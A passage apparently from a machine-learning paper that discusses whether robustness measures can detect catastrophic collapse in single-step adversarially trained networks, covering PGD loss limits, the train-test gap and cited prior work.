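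However, the loss limit also removes most collapsed networks, because their loss under PGD is high. These results therefore support using the measures on single-step networks that are still robust, but not using them to detect a collapse. The gap isn't a reliable sign of collapse either, since it returns to almost zero when accuracy under attack disappears on both training and test images. Ten-step PGD can miss a collapse, as one of Pan's runs showed, so a few failed networks may have passed the limit. Stutz and colleagues provide little further evidence, since they trained their own networks with several steps and apparently included only one single-step network from RobustBench, by Wong and colleagues.
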